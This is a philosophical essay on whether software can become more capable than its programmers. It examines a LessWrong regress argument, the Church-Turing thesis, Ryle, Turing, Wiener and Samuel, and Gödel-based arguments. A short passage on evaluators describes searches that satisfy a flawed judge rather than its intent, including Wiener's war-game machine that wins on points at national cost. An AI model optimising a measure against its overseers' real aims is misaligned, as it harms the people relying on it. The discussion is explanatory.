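# Whether Software Can Become More Intelligent Than Its Programmers If Intelligence Is Not an Algorithm

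## The argument and the terms it depends on

People who doubt that software can become more intelligent than its programmers usually start from the observation that a computer only carries out instructions. In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's proposed mechanical computer could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform, but could not originate anything. The mathematician Alan Turing addressed her remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as one of the objections to the idea that machines can think.

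A more recent argument for a similar doubt concerns where programs come from. Somebody or something has to find a program before a computer can run it. If the finder is another program, something had to find that program too, and this chain can supposedly end only at something that is not a program. Software would then depend permanently on an outside source of intelligence, with human beings as the obvious candidate.

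### The regress argument

The pseudonymous user benjayk set out this argument in a few paragraphs in *AI is not enough*, posted on 7 February 2012 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Readers disliked the post, which has a score of −37 and 39 comments in the forum's index. It is informal, and benjayk admits at the start that others had written about the idea before, but its reasoning is explicit.

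The post's argument starts with any problem that has an algorithmic solution. According to the post, either an earlier algorithm found that solution or something non-algorithmic did.

1. A program has nothing but algorithms at its disposal, so it can find solutions only by running one.
2. Each of those algorithms had itself to be found. If another algorithm found it, the same question arises about that one.
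3. The chain of finders cannot go back for ever.
4. So something non-algorithmic starts it.
5. However powerful a program is, a more powerful one is possible that no known algorithm can pick out. Every further gain in general intelligence therefore needs the non-algorithmic source again.

Steps 1 to 4 concern the origin of the first algorithm. Step 5 adds that whatever supplied that algorithm will always be needed, which challenges hopes for self-improving AI. Those hopes centre on a "seed AI". In the scenario disputed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), a seed AI is a first system slightly better than humans at general problem-solving. It designs better AI systems and so starts a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which each gain also makes the system better at finding the next one. benjayk's post argues that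 even if such a system improved itself a hundred thousand times and became more powerful by a factor too large for ordinary notation, it would still lose its lead once somebody found a better seed, and that finding one requires something other than an algorithm.

The post supports this with an example from arithmetic. The axioms of the natural numbers include that there is a number 0 and that every number has a successor. According to benjayk, nobody can derive these from anything that does not already contain them, and people adopt them because they see that they make sense. A program follows fixed rules and can learn new things only in terms of the axioms it already has, whereas general intelligence has to go beyond its rules, because rules cannot determine which rules to have. An AI could therefore never invent the natural numbers or some other simple and fundamental ideas.

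benjayk expects that intelligence might keep growing through the interplay of human and animal intuition, the precision of machines and the order of non-living nature. benjayk denies only that AI could be the sole or main driver of that growth.

In the discussion under the post, benjayk also said the argument would fail if the laws of nature were an algorithm that was simply there at the start. Everything else, including axioms, could then follow from that algorithm, and the non-algorithmic step would have happened only once, in the past. benjayk rejected this possibility, arguing that laws that merely happened to hold would be arbitrary and that the order in nature is not. benjayk also saw no reason to think the source of that order has stopped working. Step 5 relies on this last claim to justify the word "again".

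### Algorithms, programs and Turing machines

Every step of the argument depends on the word "algorithm". The nearest exact notion in logic is an effective method. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four conditions for such a method. It must consist of a finite number of exact instructions. Carrying them out without error must produce the desired result in a finite number of steps. A human being must be able to carry them out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil, and must need no insight, intuition or ingenuity to do so.

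The encyclopedia's example is the truth table, which shows whether a logical formula is true whatever the facts by checking it against every combination of true and false for its variables. This method always gives the right answer, but it quickly becomes impractical as variables are added. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ combinations, which is eight for three variables and roughly 10³⁰ for a hundred.

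"No insight" is a vague condition, and in 1936 Turing replaced the informal notion with a precise one. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an endless tape, divided into squares that each hold one symbol or none. A head reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states, and a finite table of rules fixes, for each combination of state and symbol, what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. For example, a machine that adds one to a number written as a row of strokes needs only two rules. If the head reads a stroke, it leaves the stroke in place and moves right. If it reads a blank, it writes a stroke and the machine stops. Started at the left end of three strokes, the machine stops with four on the tape. Anything that a Turing machine can work out, given unlimited time, is called Turing-computable.

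Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a coded list of another machine's rules from its own tape and follows them, so it can do the job of any other Turing machine. The list is what people now call a program, and an ordinary computer is a finite version of the universal machine. Because a program is itself a string of symbols, another program can read it, change it, or write a new one, which matters a good deal for the regress argument.

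The Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing reached independently in the mid-1930s, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Most logicians regard it as well supported and not as something one could prove, since one side of the equation is an informal idea. The support is impressive all the same. Church's definition looked nothing like Turing's, later writers added several more, and all of them turned out to pick out exactly the same mathematical functions. (Saul Kripke and a few others have argued that a proof is possible after all. Turing himself thought that every argument for the thesis was at bottom an appeal to intuition.)

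People often read more into the Church-Turing thesis than it contains. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses this mistake at length and identifies several well-known philosophers who made it. The thesis concerns what a person can do by rote with paper and pencil. It has no implications for what every possible machine, or a brain, can do, so citing Church and Turing isn't enough to refute the claim that intelligence is not an algorithm. Supporters of that claim, in turn, can't infer a limit on what an effective method achieves from the fact that following it requires no insight. For example, a clerk can add up a column of figures correctly without understanding the accounts.

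### Procedures without a guarantee

Much of the disagreement under benjayk's post came from people using "algorithm" to mean different things. One reply to *AI is not enough* distinguished two senses. In the narrow sense, an algorithm is a technique that provably accomplishes an identifiable task, perhaps with a known allowance for error. In the wide sense, it is any process that someone can describe and that sometimes stops, even if it has no guaranteed result or clear objective. The commenter noted that the difference depends partly on the observer, because unintelligible code is an algorithm only in the wide sense until somebody learns what it does and why it works. On this account, human intelligence is an algorithm only in the wide sense, and machines can run both kinds.

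The definition of an effective method is narrow because the second of its four conditions requires a guaranteed result. Without that condition, the definition still describes a list of exact instructions that a Turing machine can follow. From here on, "algorithm" means a finite set of exact instructions that a machine can carry out, with success guaranteed only where the text says so. Late in the discussion, benjayk defined the term similarly, as a "precisely formalizable procedure".

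A heuristic is a procedure that often helps but carries no guarantee. In the earlier example of a formula with a hundred variables, the task might be to find one combination of true and false values that makes the formula true. A truth table would eventually find such a combination if one exists. A heuristic might start with a random combination, change whichever single value satisfies more parts of the formula, repeat, and start over when it gets stuck. This finds an answer quickly for many formulas but runs on and on for others, and it can never establish that no answer exists. Its instructions are still exact, and a computer can easily run them.

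Both procedures are forms of search, which means they go through candidates until one meets a condition. In the general pattern, called generate and test, a generator produces candidate solutions by any method and a test, or evaluator, determines which are kept. The generator can be very simple, even random, because checking a candidate is often far easier than finding it. In the example, reading the formula once is enough to check a combination that may have taken hours to find.

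The candidates can be programs too. Another commenter under the post pointed out that a computer can produce every string of bits up to a given length, that some of those strings are algorithms, and that people can prove some of these algorithms correct and test others statistically. The next commenter replied that working through all the strings of up to 1,000 bits could take a great deal of computation, and that 1,000 bits might still be too few for an intelligent AI, so plain enumeration would probably never produce one. A further reply mentioned generators that waste less effort. Some produce only well-formed programs in a language with a strict grammar, and others assemble new programs from parts of old ones. Its example of the second kind was *macho*, a University of Illinois system that wrote small utility programs from their manual pages and a large stock of example code. benjayk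 answered that something still has to choose the generator and the test.

Learning from data is also a search, though it usually works by small adjustments rather than outright guessing. Programmers write a program with many adjustable values and a fixed procedure that runs it on examples, measures its error, and shifts the values slightly to reduce that error. After enough rounds, the values amount to a way of doing the task that no programmer wrote down and that often nobody can work out from the values. Learning can even do without human examples. A comment under *why i am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, another LessWrong post, mentions a chess program that started from the rules and a way of playing against itself. People supplied the game, the learning procedure and the goal of winning, but not a method for choosing good moves.

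### Two readings of "intelligence is not an algorithm"

The premise that intelligence is not an algorithm has two meanings. On the strong reading, which concerns what is computable, no program could do what intelligent people do, however much time, memory and training it had. On the weak reading, which concerns what people can put into words, nobody can write down an explicit method for being intelligent.

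Anyone who accepts the strong reading must deny that the mind is computable. The mathematician Richard Elwes (2012), in *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, lists the positions this leaves open. The mind might need an extra metaphysical ingredient, it might be a hypercomputer (a device that can compute more than any Turing machine), or it might rely in an essential way on something non-computable. Hypercomputers are easy to define on paper. For example, logicians have described a machine that performs its first operation in one moment, its second in half a moment, its third in a quarter, and so on, completing infinitely many operations within two moments. But Elwes doubts that a brain could be a hypercomputer.

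William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist who takes the "yes" side in *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that thinking is not computable, because computability is a mathematical notion. No such argument has won general acceptance. The best-known attempts start from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and their most prominent recent advocate is the physicist Roger Penrose. Someone can still believe the strong reading without a proof, which is roughly benjayk's position. When asked directly, benjayk conceded that an algorithm for intelligence might exist in theory but doubted it, and suggested that the brain follows laws closely while still containing some crucial behaviour that is not lawful.

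The weak reading requires much less. benjayk's example is making a cup of tea, which people manage without being able to state a precise step-by-step method. One commenter agreed with much of this, but believed that an accurate neuron-by-neuron simulation of a brain would run on any ordinary computer. The same commenter expected the function it computed to be very messy, with no simple structure. Someone can consistently hold both views, accepting the weak reading and rejecting the strong one.

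Turing's distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour makes it consistent to say that intelligence is not an algorithm and that software could still become more intelligent than its programmers. A rule of conduct is a precept that a person can knowingly follow, such as stopping at a red light. A law of behaviour is a regularity that holds of the person's body whether or not anyone has noticed it. Nobody can list rules of conduct for every situation, but this does not show that there are no laws of behaviour. A machine would need only the laws to reproduce the behaviour.

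The weak reading is true of chess, since no grandmaster can write out a method that would let a beginner choose moves at grandmaster level. Programs still play strong chess, because learning and search do not need such a method. So software can acquire a skill that is "not an algorithm" in the weak sense, possibly to a higher level than its programmers. But if the strong reading is true of inventing the axioms of the natural numbers, no program can invent them, whether people write it by hand, train it or find it by chance in a search. Anyone who can invent them would then have an ability that software will always lack, and software would need outside help wherever such an invention is required.

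Step 4 of the regress argument concludes that "something non-algorithmic" starts the chain. That phrase can be read weakly, to include a programmer's hunch that nobody has ever spelled out, or strongly, to mean only a process that no computer could carry out.

### What "more intelligent" means

Turing declined to define thinking. He thought that using the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" to decide whether machines can think would turn the question into an opinion poll. He replaced it with a question people could test, which was whether an interrogator could tell a machine from a human being in written conversation. A practical test is useful here too. One system counts as more intelligent than another if it gets better results over a range of tasks within given time and resources.

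The requirement of a range of tasks excludes the pocket calculator, which beats everybody at only one thing. The limit on time and resources excludes the truth-table method, which would outperform any logician if allowed 10³⁰ steps. Let S(A, t) be the score that system A reaches on task t within a fixed budget. A is more intelligent than B over a set of tasks if S(A, t) is at least as high as S(B, t) for every task in the set and higher for at least one. Few real comparisons meet this condition. If A wins at chess and B at writing contracts, the overall answer depends on how much each task counts, and people can reasonably disagree about that. The result also depends on whether the software is compared with one programmer working alone or with the whole team, equipped with a library and its usual tools. The definition leaves out consciousness and understanding, so a reader who thinks these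 essential to intelligence can substitute "more capable" for "more intelligent" throughout.

Given this definition, whether software can surpass the people who wrote it is a different question from whether it can keep improving itself without limit. Discussions of AI often conflate the two. Princeton LIPS's *Is AI scary?*, a post from a machine-learning research group by someone who is not worried at all, describes the usual idea that machines smarter than people would be smart enough to build machines smarter than themselves, "etc.", up to an exponential explosion. The step from "etc." to an explosion depends on an assumption about the size of the later gains.

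Suppose the programmers score 100 on some intelligence scale and their program scores 90. The program's first round of self-improvement adds 20 points, and each later round adds half as much as the one before, so its scores are 110, 120, 125, 127.5 and so on. It overtakes the programmers in the first round and keeps improving forever, but never reaches 130. If every round added 20 points, its score would grow without limit, but exponential growth would require each gain to be proportional to the score already reached.

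The philosopher David Chalmers states this assumption explicitly in his "proportionality thesis", quoted in *Why AI may not foom*, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The post expresses the thesis as the equation du/dt = su, where u is the number of upgrades made so far and s is a constant, which gives exponential growth. Someone who rejects the thesis loses this argument for an intelligence explosion, but can still hold that software will become much more intelligent than its programmers.

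benjayk's post touches both questions. Step 5 is about improvement without limit, and it is compatible with an AI that leaves its programmers far behind, as the seed AI improved a hundred thousand times over presumably would. The claim about the natural numbers bears on the first question, because it names something that people have done and that no program, according to benjayk, could ever do.

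## Whether every procedure must be chosen by another procedure

Step 2 of the regress argument assumes that every algorithm has a finder, but a computer will run a program wherever it came from. Suppose someone tosses a coin a thousand times, writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and loads the result into a computer as a program. Most programs made this way would crash or do nothing useful, but a very few would be search procedures that find other programs. If one of those came up, neither an algorithm nor an intelligence would have picked it.

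The chain of procedures choosing other procedures can be very short. One commenter under *AI is not enough* pointed out that the need for a starting algorithm produces only a "1-step regress of picking algorithms". Another said that, in practice, someone with a problem tries a few algorithms and heuristics and stops at the first that is good enough. Within a few layers of software, the tools they used trace back to a human who did not choose by any formal method. This second commenter readily granted benjayk that much, but added that it leaves open whether some program could choose as well as a human or better.

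The coin and the human programmer both count as "something non-algorithmic" in step 4. But benjayk concludes that people will always have to rely on some non-algorithmic *intelligence*, which is a stronger claim. Steps 1 to 4 don't show that intelligence is needed, because a coin also satisfies step 4.

### Turning the argument round

One commenter tested the argument by using its form to argue for the opposite conclusion. Suppose that human minds are non-algorithmic and that a person solves a problem by a non-algorithmic method. That method must have come from somewhere. If it came from another non-algorithmic method, that one must have come from somewhere too, so the chain must begin with something algorithmic. The conclusion is deliberately silly. Because the same form of argument supports opposite conclusions equally well, it gives no reason to accept either.

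benjayk answered that for minds the chain can end in something "fundamentally indeterminate", at which quantum mechanics already hints. But then an undetermined event can start a chain of programs too. In a 1948 report, Turing described "partially random" machines, in which a random process chooses between alternative operations at certain points. Anyone can build one by connecting a computer to a source of physical noise.

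Other commenters pressed benjayk to say what a non-algorithmic process is. One suggested that randomness is the only alternative to an algorithm. benjayk disagreed and proposed "non-formalizable processes", but said that nobody could define one precisely, because a precise definition would turn it into an algorithm. This makes the position hard to refute or support. Another commenter accused benjayk of begging the question by using "algorithm" broadly enough to cover everything an AI could do, but narrowly enough to exclude whatever people do that doesn't look like rule-following. I think this criticism is right in that the argument assumes the strong reading about people rather than deriving it from the regress.

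### Whether outside help is needed again

Even if the first step did require something beyond any algorithm, that would not be enough to establish step 5. A commenter imagined "the Finger of God" implanting intelligence in some creature or machine, which then designs a more intelligent one, which designs another, and so on. Only the beginning would have to be non-algorithmic, and every later step could be algorithmic. The commenter was also willing to suppose that there will always be a better AI that no algorithm can find, but this would not make an AI far more capable than people any less useful or dangerous.

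benjayk had a separate reason for expecting the need to return. A better seed AI might require a completely fresh start, and the old one could get there only by deleting itself or by building on the very part it ought to replace. A good seed AI would therefore ask people to rewrite that part. But a program can write its successor as a separate file, test it, start it and then stop, and the successor need not contain a line of the old code. The real difficulty is that the old program's test decides whether the successor takes over, and a bad test can reject a better program.

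benjayk also held that a program can never get beyond the rules it starts with. A commenter compared this to claiming that a computer cannot deal with numbers above 2³² because its processor does 32-bit arithmetic. Such a processor adds only numbers up to 4,294,967,295 in one operation. Software handles longer numbers by cutting them into blocks and carrying, as children do on paper. With blocks of two decimal digits, 4,875 + 3,968 becomes 75 + 68 = 143, so the program writes 43 and carries 1. Then 48 + 39 + 1 = 88, and the answer is 8,843. Repeating the step handles numbers of any length that fits in memory, although no rule in the processor mentions long numbers.

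benjayk conceded that a program could produce new axioms "on a meta-level", but objected that it would merely have derived them from the old ones. If the program took them from a user instead, it would no longer be a self-contained intelligence. "Derived" is doing two jobs here. It can mean that the new rules follow logically from the old, as a theorem follows from axioms. It can also mean that a process obeying the old rules produced the new ones. A chess program's preference for active bishops is derived only in the second way, since the rules for moving bits around have no logical consequences about bishops. And if brains obey physical laws, every rule that a person has ever invented is derived in that way too.

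### The axioms of the natural numbers

The same ambiguity affects benjayk's main example. In a formal system, a derivation is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. In that sense of "derivation", benjayk is right about the axioms of arithmetic, and the critics agreed.

But Giuseppe Peano, who published the best-known version of the axioms in 1889, did not derive them from a weaker system either. He arrived at them by some other process, which presumably drew on centuries of counting and on failed attempts. One commenter restated benjayk's reasoning unambiguously, as an argument whose conclusion plainly doesn't follow: humans invented arithmetic, arithmetic cannot be simplified, therefore humans are not algorithmic.

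A program can easily write the axioms down. If it prints every sentence of a suitable formal language, shortest first, it will soon print that every number has a successor. It will also print a lot of rubbish, so the hard part is recognising which sentences are worth adopting. A program could test them, for example by checking whether their consequences agree with what happens when someone combines heaps of pebbles and counts the result. Nobody in the discussion showed that such a program would find the axioms in a reasonable time. But benjayk claimed that no program could find them even in principle, and the example does not support that.

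Another commenter tried to describe the human process, borrowing from George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, a book of tactics for mathematical problems. A mathematician asks whether a similar problem has come up before, tries a simpler version, looks at the result and repeats. One step, deciding "do I like this?", is a "black box". benjayk called the loop a nice metaphor but denied that it was an algorithm in the computer scientist's sense. This is correct for the loop as described, because nobody has written out the contents of the box, but it supports only the weak reading. The commenter saw no reason to doubt that a Turing machine could simulate the box, but benjayk was unconvinced.

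### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had used a very similar regress some sixty years earlier and drawn a different conclusion. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked the "intellectualist legend", the view that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers the right rules and then follows them. On this view, a chef would have to silently recite the recipe before cooking, and a chess player would have to run through the relevant maxims before moving.

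In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) objected that considering rules is itself something people do well or badly. A man about to rescue a swimmer has to think of a rule that fits the occasion, and a recipe will not help him do that. If thinking of the right rule first required intelligently considering how to choose rules, that consideration would require another before it, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle compared this to borrowing, since no one could get a loan if no one had any money.

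Up to this point, benjayk could agree. But benjayk keeps the assumption that each finder needs an earlier finder, and adds an exceptional being at the start. Ryle drops the assumption and concludes that some intelligent acts have no earlier intelligent act behind them. In his view, sensible operations differ from silly ones in "not their parentage but their procedure". People told good jokes without having a recipe for jokes, and they reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning.

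Ryle's other example concerns a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but can't see that one follows from the other. The teacher adds a premise: if these premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts it but still can't see that the conclusion follows, so the teacher adds another, and this can go on forever. Ryle took the puzzle from Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. In his view, knowing a rule of inference means being able to make the inference, and no number of additional truths can replace that ability. Computers avoid the pupil's problem in a crude way, because a processor's circuits are built so that one electrical state leads to the next without a further rule about how to apply the rules.

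Ryle argued that performing well is not enough for intelligence. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs flawlessly, but people call only those responsible for these performances intelligent. On his account, an intelligent agent both meets standards and applies them, which includes correcting mistakes, building on successes and learning from the example of others. Learning programs do something like this, though a follower of Ryle could reply that their makers regulate them as a clockmaker regulates a clock.

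Some philosophers try to halt Ryle's regress with unconscious rules that operate mechanically. Julia Tanney raises a related objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. She thinks such rules leave the mechanism's success unexplained, and doubts that a mechanised process would still be thinking. Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, likewise reads Ryle as asking what makes an action intelligent, and as rejecting the idea that behaviour gets its intelligence from a mental cause. These are serious objections to calling a program a thinker, but they have little force against the claim that it gets better results, which is the only sense of "more intelligent" at issue here.

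### Finding a hidden string

A procedure with no insight can find a hidden string of 20 bits by guessing. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible strings, so a program that guesses blindly without repeating itself needs about half a million guesses on average and a little over a million at worst.

Now suppose that after each guess the program learns how many bits are correct. It starts with a random string, flips one bit chosen at random, keeps the change if the score rises and undoes it otherwise. A random string has about ten wrong bits. When k bits are wrong, the chance that a flip hits one of them is k/20, so the next improvement takes 20/k flips on average. Adding these up from ten wrong bits down to one gives

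20 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 59.

The program therefore needs about 60 flips instead of half a million guesses. A program that tried the positions in order would need at most 20. The improvement comes entirely from the graded score. If the program learned only whether the whole string was right, it could not tell which flips to keep and would have to guess blindly.

In this example, the evaluator already contains the answer. It counts the correct bits by comparing each guess with the hidden string, so someone put all 20 bits there beforehand and the search only copies them out. The example shows how many guesses graded feedback saves, but it can't show that a search discovers anything its designers did not know.

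Many evaluators do not contain the solution. One example is an evaluator for the task of finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. It multiplies the two candidates and compares the result with 8,051. It contains neither 83 nor 97, and its author need not know them. The number 8,051 logically determines the answer, but finding it takes some work. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still quick, but no known method for ordinary computers finds the factors in a practical time. It is therefore useful to ask whether someone could extract the solution from an evaluator without searching, as they could with the hidden string but not with the product.

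Chess is another case. Its rules fit on a few pages and determine who has won, so a referee who knows them can run a tournament between a thousand programs and keep the winner without understanding any of its moves. In general, an evaluator can be simpler than what it selects when it only has to recognise success.

### Less intelligent judges

The same point shows that a less intelligent judge can recognise a more intelligent system. On the definition used here, the judge needs to find out the scores S(A, t), not achieve them. A weak chess player can see who was checkmated. A clerk can check a long proof line by line if it is written in a formal language. Anyone who keeps a record of weather forecasts and the actual weather can compare the two.

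The method fails where success is hard to judge. Someone who asks for a thirty-year economic plan cannot quickly check whether it works, and may prefer the plan that sounds best. A search then finds whatever impresses that person. Even a search that works perfectly can give a disastrous result if the evaluator is wrong. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* quotes a 1960 example from Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). If the rules for victory in a war game don't match what a country really wants, a machine trained on them may win on points at the cost of national survival.

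benjayk's point that something still has to choose the test looks like the start of a second regress, but this one ends in the same way as the first. An evaluator can sort candidates even if nobody evaluated the evaluator. Ryle made the corresponding point about people, who can apply a standard of relevance without first considering that standard. Sometimes there are two or three levels. A chess program may judge positions by a scoring formula that it has itself adjusted, and it adjusts the formula to predict who wins. The rules of the game settle who wins, and nothing further has to settle the rules while the program is learning.

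The choice of evaluator affects how far improvement can go. In the hidden-string game, progress stops for good at a score of 20. A contest allows more improvement because each new champion sets a higher standard for challengers under the same rules, though even in chess nobody can improve on perfect play. If people want progress at something the evaluator does not measure, they or some other process must supply a new evaluator. Improvement then depends on something outside the system, but this dependence is much weaker than the one benjayk claims, because it does not require the supplier to be non-algorithmic.

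### Lovelace and Turing

The dispute over whether a machine can add anything to what its makers put in is much older than benjayk's post. Lovelace's remark comes from Note G, the last of her notes to her translation of Luigi Menabrea's article on Babbage's Analytical Engine. She wrote that the engine could follow analysis but could not anticipate any analytical relations or truths. Its role was to make available what people already knew. But she expected it to influence science indirectly, because putting formulas into a form suited to the engine would give people new insight into them.

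People may know how to order a machine to learn a task without knowing how to do the task. Ada Lovelace's claim that the Analytical Engine can do whatever people know how to order it to do does not address this case, which became apparent only with later machines.

Turing took up this possibility in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He accepted that a machine that departs from its instructions has made a mistake, but he asked his audience to imagine initial instructions that could, for good reason, modify themselves. After some time they might have changed "out of all recognition" and still be producing useful results, perhaps much more efficiently than before. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who has learnt much from his master but added much more by his own work, and he felt obliged to regard it as showing intelligence. He said that the ability to alter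 instructions provides a mechanism for learning but "does not get us very far" by itself. He also thought that a machine would need contact with human beings, and that it was unfair to expect a machine to build up a great deal alone when no human being adds very much to the body of knowledge.

In his report of the following year, Turing listed the usual reasons for thinking machine intelligence impossible. One was that a machine's intelligence could only reflect that of its creator. He likened this view to crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The teacher may be pleased that his methods worked, and may have foreseen in broad outline what the pupil would do, but he would not claim the results unless he had communicated them to the pupil himself.

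By 1950 Turing had two more replies to Lovelace. He wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. He expected critics to object that the surprise came from him and not from the machine, but he thought the more important error was to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. People still made this assumption after Turing's death. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, Burck (1964) told readers of *Fortune* that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and program. This is true, but the theorems of geometry are also the logical consequences of a handful of axioms, and mathematicians took many centuries to find them.

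"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" ends with a proposal for building a learning machine. Turing estimated that about sixty programmers working for fifty years might write an adult mind directly, if none of their work had to be discarded. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared the machine's structure to heredity, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

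Alan Turing noticed that a learning machine seems paradoxical. Learning seems to change the machine's rules, yet those rules must describe how it will react whatever happens to it, and so must never change. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which are valid for a while, and he suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. The Constitution stays largely fixed while Congress passes and repeals laws under it. Similarly, an outer loop can stay fixed while the programs inside it change.

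### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can and do transcend some of their designers' limitations, and that this makes them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the common view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. According to the article's subtitle, learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". Speed mattered to him because people who could in principle understand a machine's actions might understand them too late to intervene.

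Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM whose checkers program had learned to play better than he did, published a refutation in the same journal a few months later. He insisted that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. A program might modify its own rules, or the way it modifies them, and one machine might even design a second with greater abilities, but only after someone had instructed it how to proceed. In his view, there would always be a complete gap between carrying out human wishes, however elaborately, and having a will of its own. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still contrasted Wiener's later writings unfavourably with his earlier, calmer work.

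The two men disagreed less about performance than their titles suggest. Samuel could hardly deny that a program can outplay its author. He had put into his own program a way of improving at checkers, and its better moves came from that. His claim about "nothing" therefore applies to the method and the purpose, and it was true of his program in both respects. It gives no reason to think that the results must stay within the programmer's ability. Samuel also argued that a machine could not acquire purposes of its own, but that argument depends on a premise about people. He wrote that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and human action as mechanical as a machine's. Wiener's readers could accept that human action is as mechanical as a machine's and still deny that this makes the will an illusion.

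## What the theorems about uncomputable problems show

Wiener and Samuel disagreed about what a program can do with what people put into it. The strong reading of "intelligence is not an algorithm" goes further. It means that people can do something no program could do, whatever anyone put into it. The idea is not absurd, because logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can solve certain precisely stated problems. Supporters of the strong reading have to show that people can solve such problems.

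### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run for ever, and it can be hard to tell which. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have tried to prove since 1742, is false. Anyone with a reliable way of telling which programs stop could therefore settle the conjecture, along with many other hard questions.

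The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. No program solves it. A short proof, derived from Turing's 1936 paper, starts by assuming that one does.

1. Suppose a program H solves the problem. Given a program p and an input x, H always answers "stops" or "runs for ever", and the answer is always right.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D runs H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.
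3. Now run D on its own text. If H answers that D stops, D loops. If H answers that D runs for ever, D stops.
4. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

A more cautious H might never give a wrong answer but sometimes give none. When D is run on its own text, it then waits forever for H's answer, because either answer would be wrong. Someone who knows that H never errs can work this out, although H cannot. The person's apparent advantage over H comes from knowing that H is reliable, and a second program that started from the same fact could reach the same conclusion.

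### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published a similar result about proof. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's result applies to any consistent system S that is strong enough for the addition and multiplication of whole numbers and whose axioms and rules a machine can check. He showed how to write an arithmetical sentence, G(S), that is true exactly when S does not prove it. If S did prove G(S), S could also verify by arithmetic that the proof exists. It would then also prove the negation of G(S), and so be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore does not prove G(S), so G(S) is true.

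The halting problem leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose a formal system proved every true sentence of the form "program p never stops on input x" and no false ones. A program could then solve the halting problem by running p on x while searching the system's proofs, because eventually either p would stop or the search would find a proof that it never does. No program can solve the halting problem, so any formal system that proves no false sentences of this form must miss some true ones.

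### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines.

1. A machine has a finite number of kinds of operation and a finite number of starting assumptions.
2. Someone could write these down as rules and axioms. Whatever the machine can assert about arithmetic is then a theorem of a formal system.
3. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
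4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. So the machine cannot do everything a mind can do, and the same goes for any other machine.

An obvious reply is to add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms. Lucas answers that this makes a different machine, with its own Gödel sentence. Programmers might instead give the machine a routine that adds Gödel sentences forever. But they have to specify the routine by a finite rule, and the system that includes the rule has a Gödel sentence too. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the believer in mechanism first names a definite machine, and Lucas then has to find something it can't do.

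Turing had already remarked that nobody could beat all machines at once in this way. Lucas thought this irrelevant, because his question was whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He admitted that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects" and that the question it fails on is niggling, even trivial. So even if his argument works, it gives very little reason to think that software will stay less capable than its programmers.

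### Whether people know they are consistent

Critics have mostly attacked step 4. Gödel's reasoning establishes that if S is consistent, then G(S) is true, but S can prove that conditional too, as Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. To assert G(S) itself, a person has to know that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. People have good reasons from outside ordinary arithmetic to think it consistent. But a system that reproduced all human mathematical reasoning might be as complicated as a brain, and Chalmers sees no reason to believe that anyone could tell by examining it whether it was consistent. Without knowing that, a person would be no better able than the system to establish G(S).

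The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made a related objection in 1967. Constructing a Gödel sentence for a system requires understanding the system thoroughly, and people may never understand their own system well enough. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They could help write a very long sentence, but it would still be unclear whether the sentence was true. It is also plausible that a machine could work without anyone understanding how. In 1950, Turing explicitly allowed for machines whose builders could not describe how they operated because they had used a largely experimental method.

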